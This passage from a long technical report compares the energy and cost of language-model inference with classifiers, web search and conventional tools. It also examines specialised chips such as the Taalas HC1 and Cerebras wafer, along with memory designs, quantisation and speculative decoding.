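| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | 97.8% | 89.0% | 71.8% | 13,603 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, five examples | 98.0% | 88.4% | 73.8% | 10,274 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, zero-shot | 98.0% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 17,143 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2% | 93.3% | 76.3% | 42 |

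Including five examples in the prompt changed accuracy by two points at most, and the prompted models were tested on only 500 texts, so differences that small could be due to chance. Larger models didn't help either, with three others of 120 billion to a trillion weights scoring between 83 and 88 percent on news. Sada and colleagues attribute the 397B model's low score to its writing too much on a simple task, so different instructions might have raised the score.

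When the language model was fine-tuned on the same labels used to train the conventional software, it was the more accurate of the two on all three tasks, by four to nine points. The fine-tuned model also needs only one pass per text because it outputs a category directly instead of writing out its reasoning. It was still 1,400 times slower than naive Bayes on news. Sada and colleagues recommend naive Bayes to anyone who has enough labels, but whether that advice holds depends on how much a few points of accuracy are worth to the user.

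They measured energy only for a much smaller language model, OLMo-2-1B, which used 1.7 joules per text. Naive Bayes used about 0.02 joules, roughly one-ninetieth as much. The gap must be much larger for the 27B model. Chung and colleagues measured 0.31 joules per token for a reasoning model of similar size. At that rate, 500 thought tokens would take 155 joules, about 8,000 times as much as naive Bayes.

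The language models may have seen the product reviews during training. To check this, Sada and colleagues ran another test on social-media posts about financial news, where naive Bayes scored 81.7 percent and the zero-shot 27B model scored 73.0 percent. Naive Bayes had learned from labelled posts and can't work without them, so the test doesn't support their conclusion that it can judge sentiment better than the language models even when no labels exist.

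The two studies used the same news dataset, so together they give an idea of how much labeled examples improve accuracy. With 200 labeled examples, a linear model that counts words got 65 percent of the topics right, and one that uses sentence embeddings got 83 percent. With 10,000, naive Bayes reached 89 percent, about the same as a good language model given no labeled examples. Sada and colleagues found that naive Bayes also needed around 10,000 to match a language model on newsgroup posts, and that it never matched one on product reviews.

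### Finding bugs in parallel programs

Some conventional software also takes a lot of computing power to run. Programs on supercomputers divide their work among many processors, which usually exchange data through a standard called MPI. A mistake in these exchanges can make the whole program freeze. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to find such mistakes. The researchers tested MUST and ITAC, conventional tools that run a program and check its messages, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small neural classifier they built. To train the classifier, they collected about 2,000 programs and made 34,000 altered copies, most with a deliberate error.

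The table gives their accuracy on a public collection of about 2,000 short test programs. An example of an invalid parameter is a negative number for the processor that a message is addressed to.

| Method | Invalid parameters | Errors of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 79.1% | 75.6% |
| MUST | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| ITAC | 87.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude, simple prompt | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| Claude, refined prompt | 93.6% | 79.0% |

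Claude was best at finding invalid parameters, but its score may be somewhat inflated because Auville and colleagues had refined the prompt using samples from the same collection. ITAC was best at finding errors in general.

Training the small classifier took 24.4 Wh, and running it takes about 0.0073 Wh per 1,000 tokens of code. Auville and colleagues tested it against Claude, whose energy use they couldn't measure. Their energy comparison uses a figure from an earlier study, 0.42 Wh for a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is 58 times the classifier's figure, not about 100 times as they report. If 0.42 Wh is roughly right for one program of 1,000 tokens, the classifier will have saved as much energy as its training used after about 60 programs.

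The conventional tools are closer to the language model in energy use. MUST took 58 minutes to check the whole collection and ITAC took 27, or about 1.7 and 0.8 seconds per program. If we assume the machine draws 300 watts, that comes to 0.15 and 0.07 Wh, so a GPT-4o query would use only three to six times as much energy. These programs are short, and to check a real application, the tools have to compile it and run it in full. Auville and colleagues judged that doing this for their 36,000 programs would take more resources than running a language model on them.

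### Does a chatbot use ten times as much energy as a web search?

Many articles say that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces this claim to a 2023 interview with John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Hennessy was comparing costs rather than electricity use. An estimate published in October 2023 put a ChatGPT query at about 3 Wh, ten times the 0.3 Wh that Google had given for a search.

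Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* traces the 3 Wh figure to a different source, a calculation that assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query, on older chips running at full power. Few chats are that long. Assuming 500 output tokens and newer chips, Epoch AI estimates that a GPT-4o query uses about 0.3 Wh, close to the figures that Google and OpenAI later published for their own chatbots.

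The search figure dates from 2009, when Google's *Energy and the Internet* (2009) put an average query at about 1 kilojoule, or 0.3 Wh. According to eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims*, this included work done in advance, such as building the search index. Vanderbauwhede (2024), in *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search*, updated it for more efficient hardware and cooling:

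0.3 × (1.10 / 1.16) × (1 / 6.70) ≈ 0.04 Wh

The first fraction is the improvement in PUE, and 6.70 is the estimated gain in hardware efficiency over 12 years, extrapolated from an industry trend between 2010 and 2018. The result is an estimate that also assumes a search takes as much computing as it did in 2009, though Epoch AI points out that searches may have become more complex.

The result depends largely on which figure is used for the energy of a search. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) uses the 2009 figure and finds that a chatbot query takes 40 percent more energy than a search. *From Perception to Action* (2026) uses 0.04 Wh and finds that a query takes nearly ten times as much energy as a search, although its chatbot figure is slightly lower than the first paper's. The table shows the ratio for four chatbot figures.

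| Chatbot figure | Compared with 0.3 Wh per search | Compared with 0.04 Wh per search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Wh, the 2023 estimate | 10 | 75 |
| 0.34 Wh, OpenAI's average query | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.24 Wh, Google's median prompt | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 Wh, including model development | 2 | 15 |

The last figure, from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), is for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. It may be the fairest one to compare with a search figure that includes building the index. Vanderbauwhede's estimate of about 60 times combines the updated search figure with old chatbot figures of 1 to 10 Wh. With current figures, a chatbot query uses perhaps 6 to 15 times as much energy as a conventional search. The familiar factor of ten falls in that range because the old figures for chatbots and searches were both too high, by similar proportions.

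The difference per query is about 0.2 Wh, small compared with what the user's own computer uses. *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Ritchie, 2025) equates 0.24 Wh with 17 seconds of running a laptop. If a chatbot's answer saved someone 15 seconds of opening and reading web pages, and they switched the laptop off that much sooner, the two methods would use about the same energy.

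A small language model can also use as little energy as a web search. *As We May Search* (2026) measured 0.027 Wh per question for a small model that ran entirely on an Apple M1 computer, less than Vanderbauwhede's estimate for a web search. A search engine uses far more energy if it has a language model judge every candidate document. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) reports that a light program trained to imitate those judgments used 3.3 percent as much energy as the language model. On average, 46 percent of the light program's top ten results were relevant, compared with 53 percent when the language model judged every document.

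### When a small classifier pays for itself

For many tasks, the alternative to a language model is a person. If someone spends 30 seconds categorising a comment on a 50-watt laptop, the laptop uses 0.42 Wh, more than the 0.26 Wh that Qwen 2.5 72B used in Zschache and Hartwig's inefficient set-up. Even a small classifier needs people to label examples and write the software. Conventional error checkers need still more expert work, because programmers have to write rules for each kind of mistake. A general language model can start with a list of categories and a few lines of instructions.

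A classifier therefore has a high fixed cost and costs almost nothing to run, while a language model costs something for every item. Leaving out the classifier's running cost, the two break even after

n = (L × a + D) / c

items, where L is the number of labels, a is the cost of each one, D is the cost of writing the software, and c is the language model's cost per item. The formula works for money and for energy.

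Suppose a label takes 30 seconds of work at $20 an hour, or 17 cents, and writing the software takes one day and costs $500. Assume also that everyone uses a 50-watt laptop and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The next table gives the break-even points for 200 labels, which might be enough for a linear model with sentence embeddings, and for 10,000, which naive Bayes needed to match a language model on topics. The busy server in the table is the one described above, which uses about 80 joules per comment.

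| Language model | 200 labels, money | 200 labels, energy | 10,000 labels, money | 10,000 labels, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B on a busy server | 12 million items | 21,000 | 47 million | 200,000 |
| 72B, as Zschache and Hartwig ran it | 550,000 | 1,900 | 2.2 million | 18,000 |
| 70B with reasoning, as they ran it | 36,000 | 130 | 145,000 | 1,200 |

The wages and working times are assumptions. A paid service would charge more than the rent alone for a busy server. At $3 per million input tokens, for example, each comment would cost about the amount shown in the second row.

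The classifier breaks even on energy over a hundred times sooner than it does on money, because labour costs far more than electricity. With 200 labels and a busy server, an organisation sorting a million texts would save money by using the language model, but would use nearly 50 times as much energy as with the classifier. A higher electricity price would barely change the saving, because the electricity for those million texts costs about $2 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

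A language model can also write the labels used to train a small classifier. On the busy server, 10,000 labels would cost about 50 cents instead of $1,700, although the classifier would also learn the language model's mistakes. *Text2Graph* (2025) tests a similar method, in which a language model labels some of the texts and a small model labels the rest using similarities between the texts. When the language model labelled more of the news stories, performance rose by only about 0.02, while energy use more than quadrupled.

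Even a zero-shot model has to be tested on a few hundred labelled texts, because without them nobody can tell whether it is right 90 percent of the time or 50. An organisation that has paid for those labels could label a few hundred more texts and train a linear model for comparison. But if the categories change every few months, it has to pay for new labels each time to retrain the linear model, while the language model needs only a new prompt.

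Building a classifier isn't worth the money for a job as small as sorting the 378 comments on nuclear waste. A person taking 30 seconds per comment could sort them all in a little over three hours, for about $63.

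## How much can specialised chips save?

A chip with the weights of an 8B model built into its circuits uses about 0.012 joules per token. A GPU running the same model uses roughly 250 times as much energy per token when it serves one user, but only about 3 to 8 times as much with a full batch. The gap is smaller with a full batch because specialised chips save energy mainly by not fetching weights from separate memory, and batching shares each fetch among many users.

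An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of work. Some ASICs run any neural network, some also hold the weights on the chip, and the most specialised run a single model. The table compares four designs. The speeds come from heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* and are for one user of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024.

| Chip | Where the weights are | Capacity | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Tokens per second |
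|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | HBM beside the chip | 141 GB | 4.8 | 230 |
| Groq 3 | Memory on the chip | 0.5 GB | 150 | 609 (earlier Groq chips) |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Memory on the chip | 44 GB | 21,000 | 1,936 |
| Taalas HC1 | The circuits | 8 billion weights | Doesn't apply | About 17,000 |

### GPUs and TPUs

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units and can run almost any program that splits into parallel pieces. Google's TPU leaves out the graphics hardware and much of the machinery for handling instructions. It passes numbers directly between neighbouring multipliers in a large grid, which suits matrix multiplication. GPUs and TPUs both keep the weights in HBM, as do Amazon's Inferentia and Microsoft's Maia 200.

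More efficient arithmetic saves almost no energy when a chip decodes for one user. On an A100 running the 8B model, even arithmetic that used no energy would save less than 1 percent of the total. With a batch of 100, reading the weights takes only 0.017 joules per token, not much more than the 0.011 joules for arithmetic. A TPU's design should therefore help most in prefill and with large batches.

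Manufacturers have improved decode mainly by adding faster memory. Ma and Patterson list a maximum bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second for one HBM stack in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026. The H100 has five stacks, and Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has eight. But the price of HBM rose by about 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while the price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025.

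General-purpose chips still improve quickly. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 rack produce 20 times as many tokens as H100s when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as many at 120 tokens per second. A specialised chip has to beat the GPUs on sale when it arrives, which may be much better than those on sale when its design began. GPUs can also run a new model as soon as someone has written the software for it.

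### Weights in on-chip memory

Processor caches use SRAM, a type of memory that is very fast but usually takes six transistors per bit. DRAM, the type used in HBM, takes one transistor and a capacitor per bit, but manufacturers make it by a different process, on separate chips. The American companies Groq and Cerebras built accelerators that store the weights in SRAM, so the processors don't have to fetch them from separate DRAM chips.

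Each current Groq chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes per second, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*. The Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 22 terabytes per second. The Groq chip could read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds, while Rubin would take 13 milliseconds to read its own. But the 8B model's 16 gigabytes of weights would fill 32 Groq chips, with no room for a KV cache.

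Cerebras gets more SRAM into one device by leaving a silicon wafer whole instead of cutting it into separate chips, as other manufacturers do. It connects 84 blocks on the wafer into one chip of 46,225 square millimetres, more than 50 times the size of a large GPU. Every wafer has defects, so the chip has about 970,000 small cores and uses 900,000 of them. The WSE-3, the current version, draws 25 kilowatts.

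The Cerebras wafer has far less arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth than a GPU. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second, but Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes seven out of eight weights are zero. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 quadrillion. Dividing this by the wafer's memory bandwidth gives 0.74 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100 GPU. Decode for one user takes 1 operation per byte, so the wafer doesn't need a large batch to keep its arithmetic units supplied with weights.

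A single user still can't keep the whole wafer busy. At 1,936 tokens per second, the 8B model reads about 31 terabytes of weights per second, or 0.15 percent of the wafer's bandwidth. Each token has to pass through the layers in order, so while one layer is running, the cores that hold the others have no work to do for that user. They can process other users' tokens if there is room for those users' caches.

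The main limitation is memory capacity. With 8-bit weights, Llama 3.1 405B fits in the memory of six H100s, which together draw about 4 kilowatts, but it would fill ten wafers, which together draw 250 kilowatts. The wafers would produce tokens much faster, but an operator needs enough demand to justify 250 kilowatts of equipment for one model. Connecting wafers is also difficult, because each has only 150 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the outside. Xie and colleagues call this the weakest part of the design.

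Cooling adds to the cost. The WSE-3 needs water at about 21°C, which the Cerebras site in Oklahoma supplies with a large chiller plant. Nvidia's GB200 racks can use water at up to 45°C, so their operators can run without chillers for more of the year. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost $450,000, including a server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for KV caches. The wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of that total.

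Customers pay for speed even when it uses more hardware. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was supposed to run 2.5 times as fast. When Opus 4.7 came out without a fast mode, many engineers at SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Xie and colleagues work, stayed with the older model. OpenAI has contracted for 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing.

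### Nvidia and Groq

Groq's first chip had less than half as much SRAM as the current one. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) argues that this made its output per watt too low for most large installations. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reported at $20 billion and took on much of Groq's design team. Nvidia unveiled the Groq 3 chip in March 2026 and announced in August that its LPX rack, which holds up to 256 of the chips, was in full production.

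The rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM. In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, it ran Google's Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of text. Nvidia sells the rack as an addition to its Rubin GPUs, which process the input and hold large amounts of data while the Groq chips speed up decode.

Nvidia also advertises ten times more revenue per watt from the combination. This is a projection that includes higher prices for faster tokens, so it doesn't mean that a token takes a tenth of the energy.

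### The Taalas HC1

In February 2026, Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced the HC1, a chip that runs only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) gives its size as 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that current equipment can make in one piece. The chip has 53 billion transistors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process, which is a few years old.

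The weights are in mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents are part of the wiring and can't change after manufacture. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. The company hasn't explained how. If every weight takes one transistor, the whole model needs about 8 billion. Storing the weights in SRAM, even at 3 bits each, would take 144 billion transistors, nearly three times as many as the chip has.

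To make the model fit, Taalas cut most weights to 3 bits and kept others at 6. Bajic concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this makes the model somewhat worse than the GPU version. Taalas doesn't say by how much, and heise online questions how well the model would handle tasks more complex than chat.

The chip also has SRAM for the KV cache, which changes with every request. Taalas hasn't said how much, but the number of transistors sets a limit. If all 45 billion transistors not used for the weights were SRAM, they would hold about 0.9 gigabytes, enough for 7,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. The actual amount of SRAM must be lower because some of those transistors do other work, although using fewer bits per number would fit more tokens in the same space. Taalas tested the chip with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Llama 3.1 8B can handle 128,000 tokens on a GPU.

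Bajic puts the speed at 17,000 tokens per second for each user. In the public demonstration, heise online reached almost 16,000, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 for ordinary questions. At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds, or less than 2 microseconds per layer. To match this with 16-bit weights, a GPU would have to read 272 terabytes per second from memory, 81 times the H100's bandwidth.

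### About 12 millijoules per token

Bajic told The Next Platform that one HC1 card uses about 200 watts and that a server with ten cards uses 2,500. The two figures are consistent, since the server's two ordinary processors and other parts could easily take the remaining 500 watts. The energy per token is then

200 / 17,000 ≈ 0.012 joules

for the card alone and 250 / 17,000, or 0.015 joules, with its share of the server. At the 15,000 tokens per second that CNX Software saw, the card would use 0.013.

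Both power figures come from Taalas, and no outside measurement confirms them. Taalas also claims a tenfold reduction in power, but sources disagree about the baseline. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) takes it to be the H200, while CNX Software takes it to be Cerebras. Cerebras seems more likely, because a server with ten HC1 cards draws a tenth of the 25 kilowatts that one Cerebras wafer uses. A tenth of the H200's 700 watts would be 70 watts, well below the 200 watts Bajic gives.

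The estimate also assumes that 17,000 tokens per second is the chip's total output. If the chip can process several users' tokens at once, each in a different layer, its total output could be higher and the energy per token lower.

The HC1 uses 0.012 joules for 16 billion operations, or about 0.74 picojoules per operation for everything on the card. The A100, an older GPU, uses 0.70 picojoules per operation for the arithmetic alone. Hard-wiring the weights therefore removes nearly all the energy that a GPU spends on fetching them, but the chip still uses about as much energy as the A100 uses for arithmetic. Large further savings would have to come from arithmetic that uses less energy, for example through newer manufacturing or fewer bits.

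### A fair comparison with a GPU

SiliconANGLE reports Taalas's claim that its HC1 chip is 73 times as fast as the H200. That figure compares the speed one user gets, but large services run each GPU for many users at once. Energy per token depends on the chip's total output, which is far higher when a GPU processes a full batch of requests.

If each request has 2,000 tokens of text, as in Taalas's test, the calculation from the section on memory bandwidth gives the H100 room for 244 requests at once. The chip reads 80 gigabytes per pass, which takes 24 milliseconds, and produces about 10,200 tokens per second across all requests. That comes to 0.07 joules per token, or 0.09 if the chip sustains only 75 percent of its rated bandwidth. With weights and cache at 8 bits, it has room for about 550 requests and uses about 0.03 joules per token.

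The same method gives a rough best case for Cerebras. After loading the 8B model at 16 bits, the WSE-3 has 28 gigabytes left, enough for 107 requests at once. If each could still run at 1,936 tokens per second, the wafer would produce about 207,000 tokens per second in total.

| Chip and load | Power, watts | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
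| H200, one user | 700 | 230 | 230 | 3.0 |
| H100, full batch, 16 bits | 700 | 42 | 10,200 | 0.07 |
| H100, full batch, 8 bits | 700 | 42 | 23,000 | 0.03 |
| WSE-3, one user | 25,000 | 1,936 | 1,936 | 13 |
| WSE-3, full memory, 16 bits | 25,000 | 1,936 | 207,000 | 0.12 |
| HC1 | 200 | 17,000 | 17,000 | 0.012 |

The full-batch rows are calculations, and real systems would do somewhat worse. But the 16-bit H100 figure agrees with the measured 0.07 joules per output token that Vartziotis and colleagues cite for an 8B model. By this estimate, Cerebras uses more energy per token than a well-loaded GPU, but it answers each user nearly 50 times as fast.

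The HC1 is more efficient than a GPU even when the GPU has a full batch, by 6 to 8 times if the GPU runs the 16-bit version of the model and about 2.5 times if it runs the 8-bit version. The 8-bit comparison is probably fairer, because part of the HC1's saving comes from using even fewer bits. However, the H100 is made with a more advanced manufacturing process, which a newer HC1 could also benefit from.

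The comparison also depends on the number of users. An H100 needs hundreds of simultaneous requests to reach 0.03 or 0.07 joules, while the HC1 reaches 0.012 with one. For a business with two or three people using a model at any moment, the HC1's advantage is close to 250-fold while the chips are working. Taalas hasn't published the HC1's idle power, so it's unclear whether the advantage lasts through quiet periods.

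Faster output is also useful in itself because each user waits less. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 thought tokens before it answers would take 43 seconds to write them at 230 tokens per second, but 0.6 seconds at 17,000. The HC1's model isn't a reasoning model, but Taalas planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on the same type of chip in 2026.

### The price of a fixed model

A finished HC1 can only run the model built into its circuits. A modern chip has more than 100 layers, each made with its own pattern, and Taalas reduces the cost of switching models by changing only two of them. The company says it can turn a new set of weights into working cards in two months. Paresh Kharya, its head of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering a reasonable number of chips for it.

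Nobody outside Taalas has confirmed its two-month figure. The HC1 appeared 19 months after Llama 3.1 8B, though that includes designing the first version of the chip. Taalas chose the chip's unusual 3-bit format when the industry had no standard for numbers with so few bits, and it plans to use a standard 4-bit format next. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, takes this as a sign of a long lead time for new models.

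Small changes are possible without new silicon. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds two narrow tables, A and B, beside a large table of weights W, so that the layer calculates

Wx + B(Ax)

where x is the list of numbers for the current token. W stays in the wiring, while A and B are in SRAM and can change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapters are 16 numbers wide, A and B together hold 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. This is usually enough to teach a model a company's style or a narrow task, but it can't turn an 8B model from 2024 into a much more capable one.

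Models change quickly. Yang and Armour tested 86 open models released between July 2024 and August 2026. The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to the model they have. The engineers who stayed with Opus 4.6 are some evidence of attachment, but the claim about releases is doubtful, since Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 by May 2026 and was preparing another model.

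A short life makes the hardware more expensive per month of use. If an operator replaces its model every six months and the chips take two months to arrive, they work for only four months. A GPU might work for three years, nine times as long. Bajic says the HC1 costs 20 times less to build than current systems. Even if that held for each unit of output, the short life would reduce the advantage to about twofold. The chips would stay useful longer in jobs that don't need the newest model, such as sorting messages or simple translation.

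These savings come mostly from needing less hardware. An HC1 running at full output for a year produces about 540 billion tokens. Producing the same number on H100s, running the 16-bit version with full batches, would use 8,500 more kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $850 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would also take 1.7 H100s, which would cost about $29,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each.

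An operator would need to serve 34 answers of 500 tokens every second, or about 3 million a day, to keep one HC1 fully busy. Large internet companies have that much demand for one small model, but a card in an ordinary office would be idle nearly all the time.

### Larger models and AMD's purchase

Taalas planned to release its second-generation chip, the HC2, in winter 2026. It should hold about 20 billion weights, 2.5 times as many as the HC1. Larger models would run on several cards, each handling some of the layers and passing its results to the next. A model with a trillion weights would take 50 chips. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, needs about 35.

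Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, would fill 12 HC2 chips, but each token would use less than a tenth of the weights on them. The buyer pays for all the silicon, and unused circuits still leak some power. However, a hard-wired chip doesn't read weights from memory, so it can do without the very large batches that GPUs need for mixtures of experts.

The American chip company AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), published by the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the purchase closed on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions.

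AMD plans to use Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs, but LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) notes that AMD hasn't explained how. Judging by Nvidia's use of Groq, the GPUs might process long inputs and store the KV caches while the specialised chips generate tokens. This would ease the HC1's shortage of memory for long texts, but reading the caches from HBM would again take energy for every token.

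### Faster memory instead of fixed weights

Ma and Patterson think SRAM alone is not enough for language models. Cerebras and Groq started about a decade ago, when models were small enough for using only SRAM to be plausible, and both later had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson recommend keeping the weights in separate, rewritable memory and either making that memory larger or reducing the energy needed to read it.

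**High-bandwidth flash** would stack flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM. Each stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and would be read at the same speed of 1,638 gigabytes per second. With 8-bit weights, DeepSeek R1 would fit in two flash stacks instead of 14 HBM stacks. But each read takes microseconds to begin and returns at least 4,096 bytes, and repeated writing wears flash out. It would therefore suit weights and reference texts that rarely change, while the KV cache would stay in DRAM.

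**Processing near memory.** A processor on a separate chip close to the memory gets two to five times the bandwidth per watt of a standard design. Placing small processors inside the memory chips raises this to five to ten times. But Ma and Patterson prefer separate chips for data centres, because with processors inside the memory, software would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data. The 8B model would need at least 250 pieces. With separate chips, each piece can be 16 to 32 gigabytes, so the whole model could fit in one.

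**3D stacking.** Manufacturers can also put the processor directly under or over the memory, joined by thousands of vertical connections. The simplest version adds arithmetic units to the chip at the bottom of an HBM stack. It has the same bandwidth as ordinary HBM but uses a third to a half of the power, because the data travels a shorter distance. Stacked chips are hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic per byte that the processor can run slowly, which limits its heat.

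The next table applies these ratios to a single read of the 8B model's 16 gigabytes of weights. The estimates use HBM4 as the standard design and include only memory power.

| Memory | Picojoules per byte | Joules per reading |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 24 | 0.39 |
| High-bandwidth flash | Up to 49 | Up to 0.78 |
| Processor in the base of an HBM stack | 8 to 12 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Processing near memory | 5 to 12 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
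| Processing inside memory | 2.4 to 5 | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Flash could use up to twice as much energy per byte as HBM, so its saving would come from holding a large model in fewer stacks and accelerators. The other designs would reduce the energy for one user by a factor of two to ten, but they would still use more than the HC1's 0.012 joules. However, they could run any model, and batching would further reduce their energy per token. At a batch of 10, even the processor in the base of an HBM stack would need only 0.013 to 0.020 joules per token to read the weights, not counting the energy for arithmetic and the KV cache.

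### The remaining gap with a compressor

At 4.5 bytes per token, the HC1 uses about 2,600 joules per megabyte of text. In the estimates for conventional compressors, xz uses 3.1 joules to compress a megabyte and 0.09 to decompress it, while zstd at its fast setting uses 0.05 and 0.008. The HC1 would therefore use about 840 times as much energy as xz to compress text and 29,000 times as much to decompress it. Compared with zstd, it would use about 52,000 times as much to compress and 330,000 times as much to decompress.

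This assumes that software could get each token's probability from the chip, which compression requires. The HC1 would still use much less energy than existing compressors based on language models. The half-billion-weight Qwen model on an H100 takes an estimated 16,200 joules per megabyte to decompress text, six times as much as the HC1, although the HC1's model has sixteen times as many weights. But at 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 would decompress only about 77 kilobytes of text per second, while zstd decompresses more than a gigabyte per second.

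Changing the memory could not close this gap, because the HC1 has already eliminated the energy used to fetch weights. An 8B model performs about 3.6 billion operations per byte of text. To match zstd's 0.05 joules per megabyte, a chip would have to use about 0.000014 picojoules per operation, roughly 1/50,000 of what the HC1 uses.

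## How fast are the costs falling, and what pushes them back up?

The price of reaching a fixed score on an AI benchmark has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Electricity use and total spending are rising anyway, because people use models more and give them longer tasks. Most published trends concern the price customers pay, which can change independently of the energy a model uses and the operator's cost of running it.

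### Doing less work per token

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. To go from 16 bits to 4, software divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block so that dividing the largest weight by it gives 7 or −7. It then divides every weight in the block by that scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. The chip multiplies these whole numbers by the scale when it uses the weights. Here is an example block of four weights with a scale of 0.063.

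| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | 0.31 |
| −0.12 | −2 | −0.13 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.06 |
| −0.44 | −7 | −0.44 |

If the last weight were −4.4, the scale would be ten times as large and the other three would all round to zero. Giving each small block of weights its own scale confines this error to one block. With a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, the 8B model takes up 4.5 gigabytes instead of 16, so a chip serving one user reads 3.6 times fewer bytes of weights per token. Measured energy savings are smaller than the reduction in bytes. Niu and colleagues halved the size of the weights by going from 16 bits to 8, and energy use fell by 30 percent.

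Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ordinary training text shows only the token that came next. A large model can also supply its probabilities for all the other tokens, so the small model learns that "floor" would complete "The cat sat on the" nearly as well as "mat", and that "parliament" would not. Google's Flash models are distilled versions of larger Gemini models. The saving depends on how much quality the user will give up. In the web-search comparison, the light program used 3.3 percent as much energy as the language model it imitated, but found fewer relevant results.

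Mixtures of experts use only some of their weights for each token. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, say this reduces computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. The energy saving can be much smaller. Chung and colleagues measured a 3.56-fold difference between a dense Qwen model and a mixture of experts. The design seems to suit large models better than small ones. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared open models by the cost of running GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Mixtures of experts were often the cheapest way to get a high score, but dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size. They caution that the mixtures of experts were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

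In speculative decoding, the software compares the two models' probabilities for each token the small model drafts to decide whether to keep it. If the small model gives the token a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.6, the software accepts it with a probability of 0.6 / 0.8, or three times in four. If the large model gives the token a higher probability than the small model does, the software always accepts it. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does. The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

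If the small model drafts k tokens and each has the same chance a of acceptance, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, speculative decoding produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. The speedup is smaller because drafting takes time, and Erdil estimated only about a doubling at the same acceptance rate. The method also adds arithmetic, since the large model processes five positions to get those 3.4 tokens. The extra work has little effect on speed while the arithmetic units are mostly idle, but it slows a server down if arithmetic is already the limit.

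### Energy per prompt at Google

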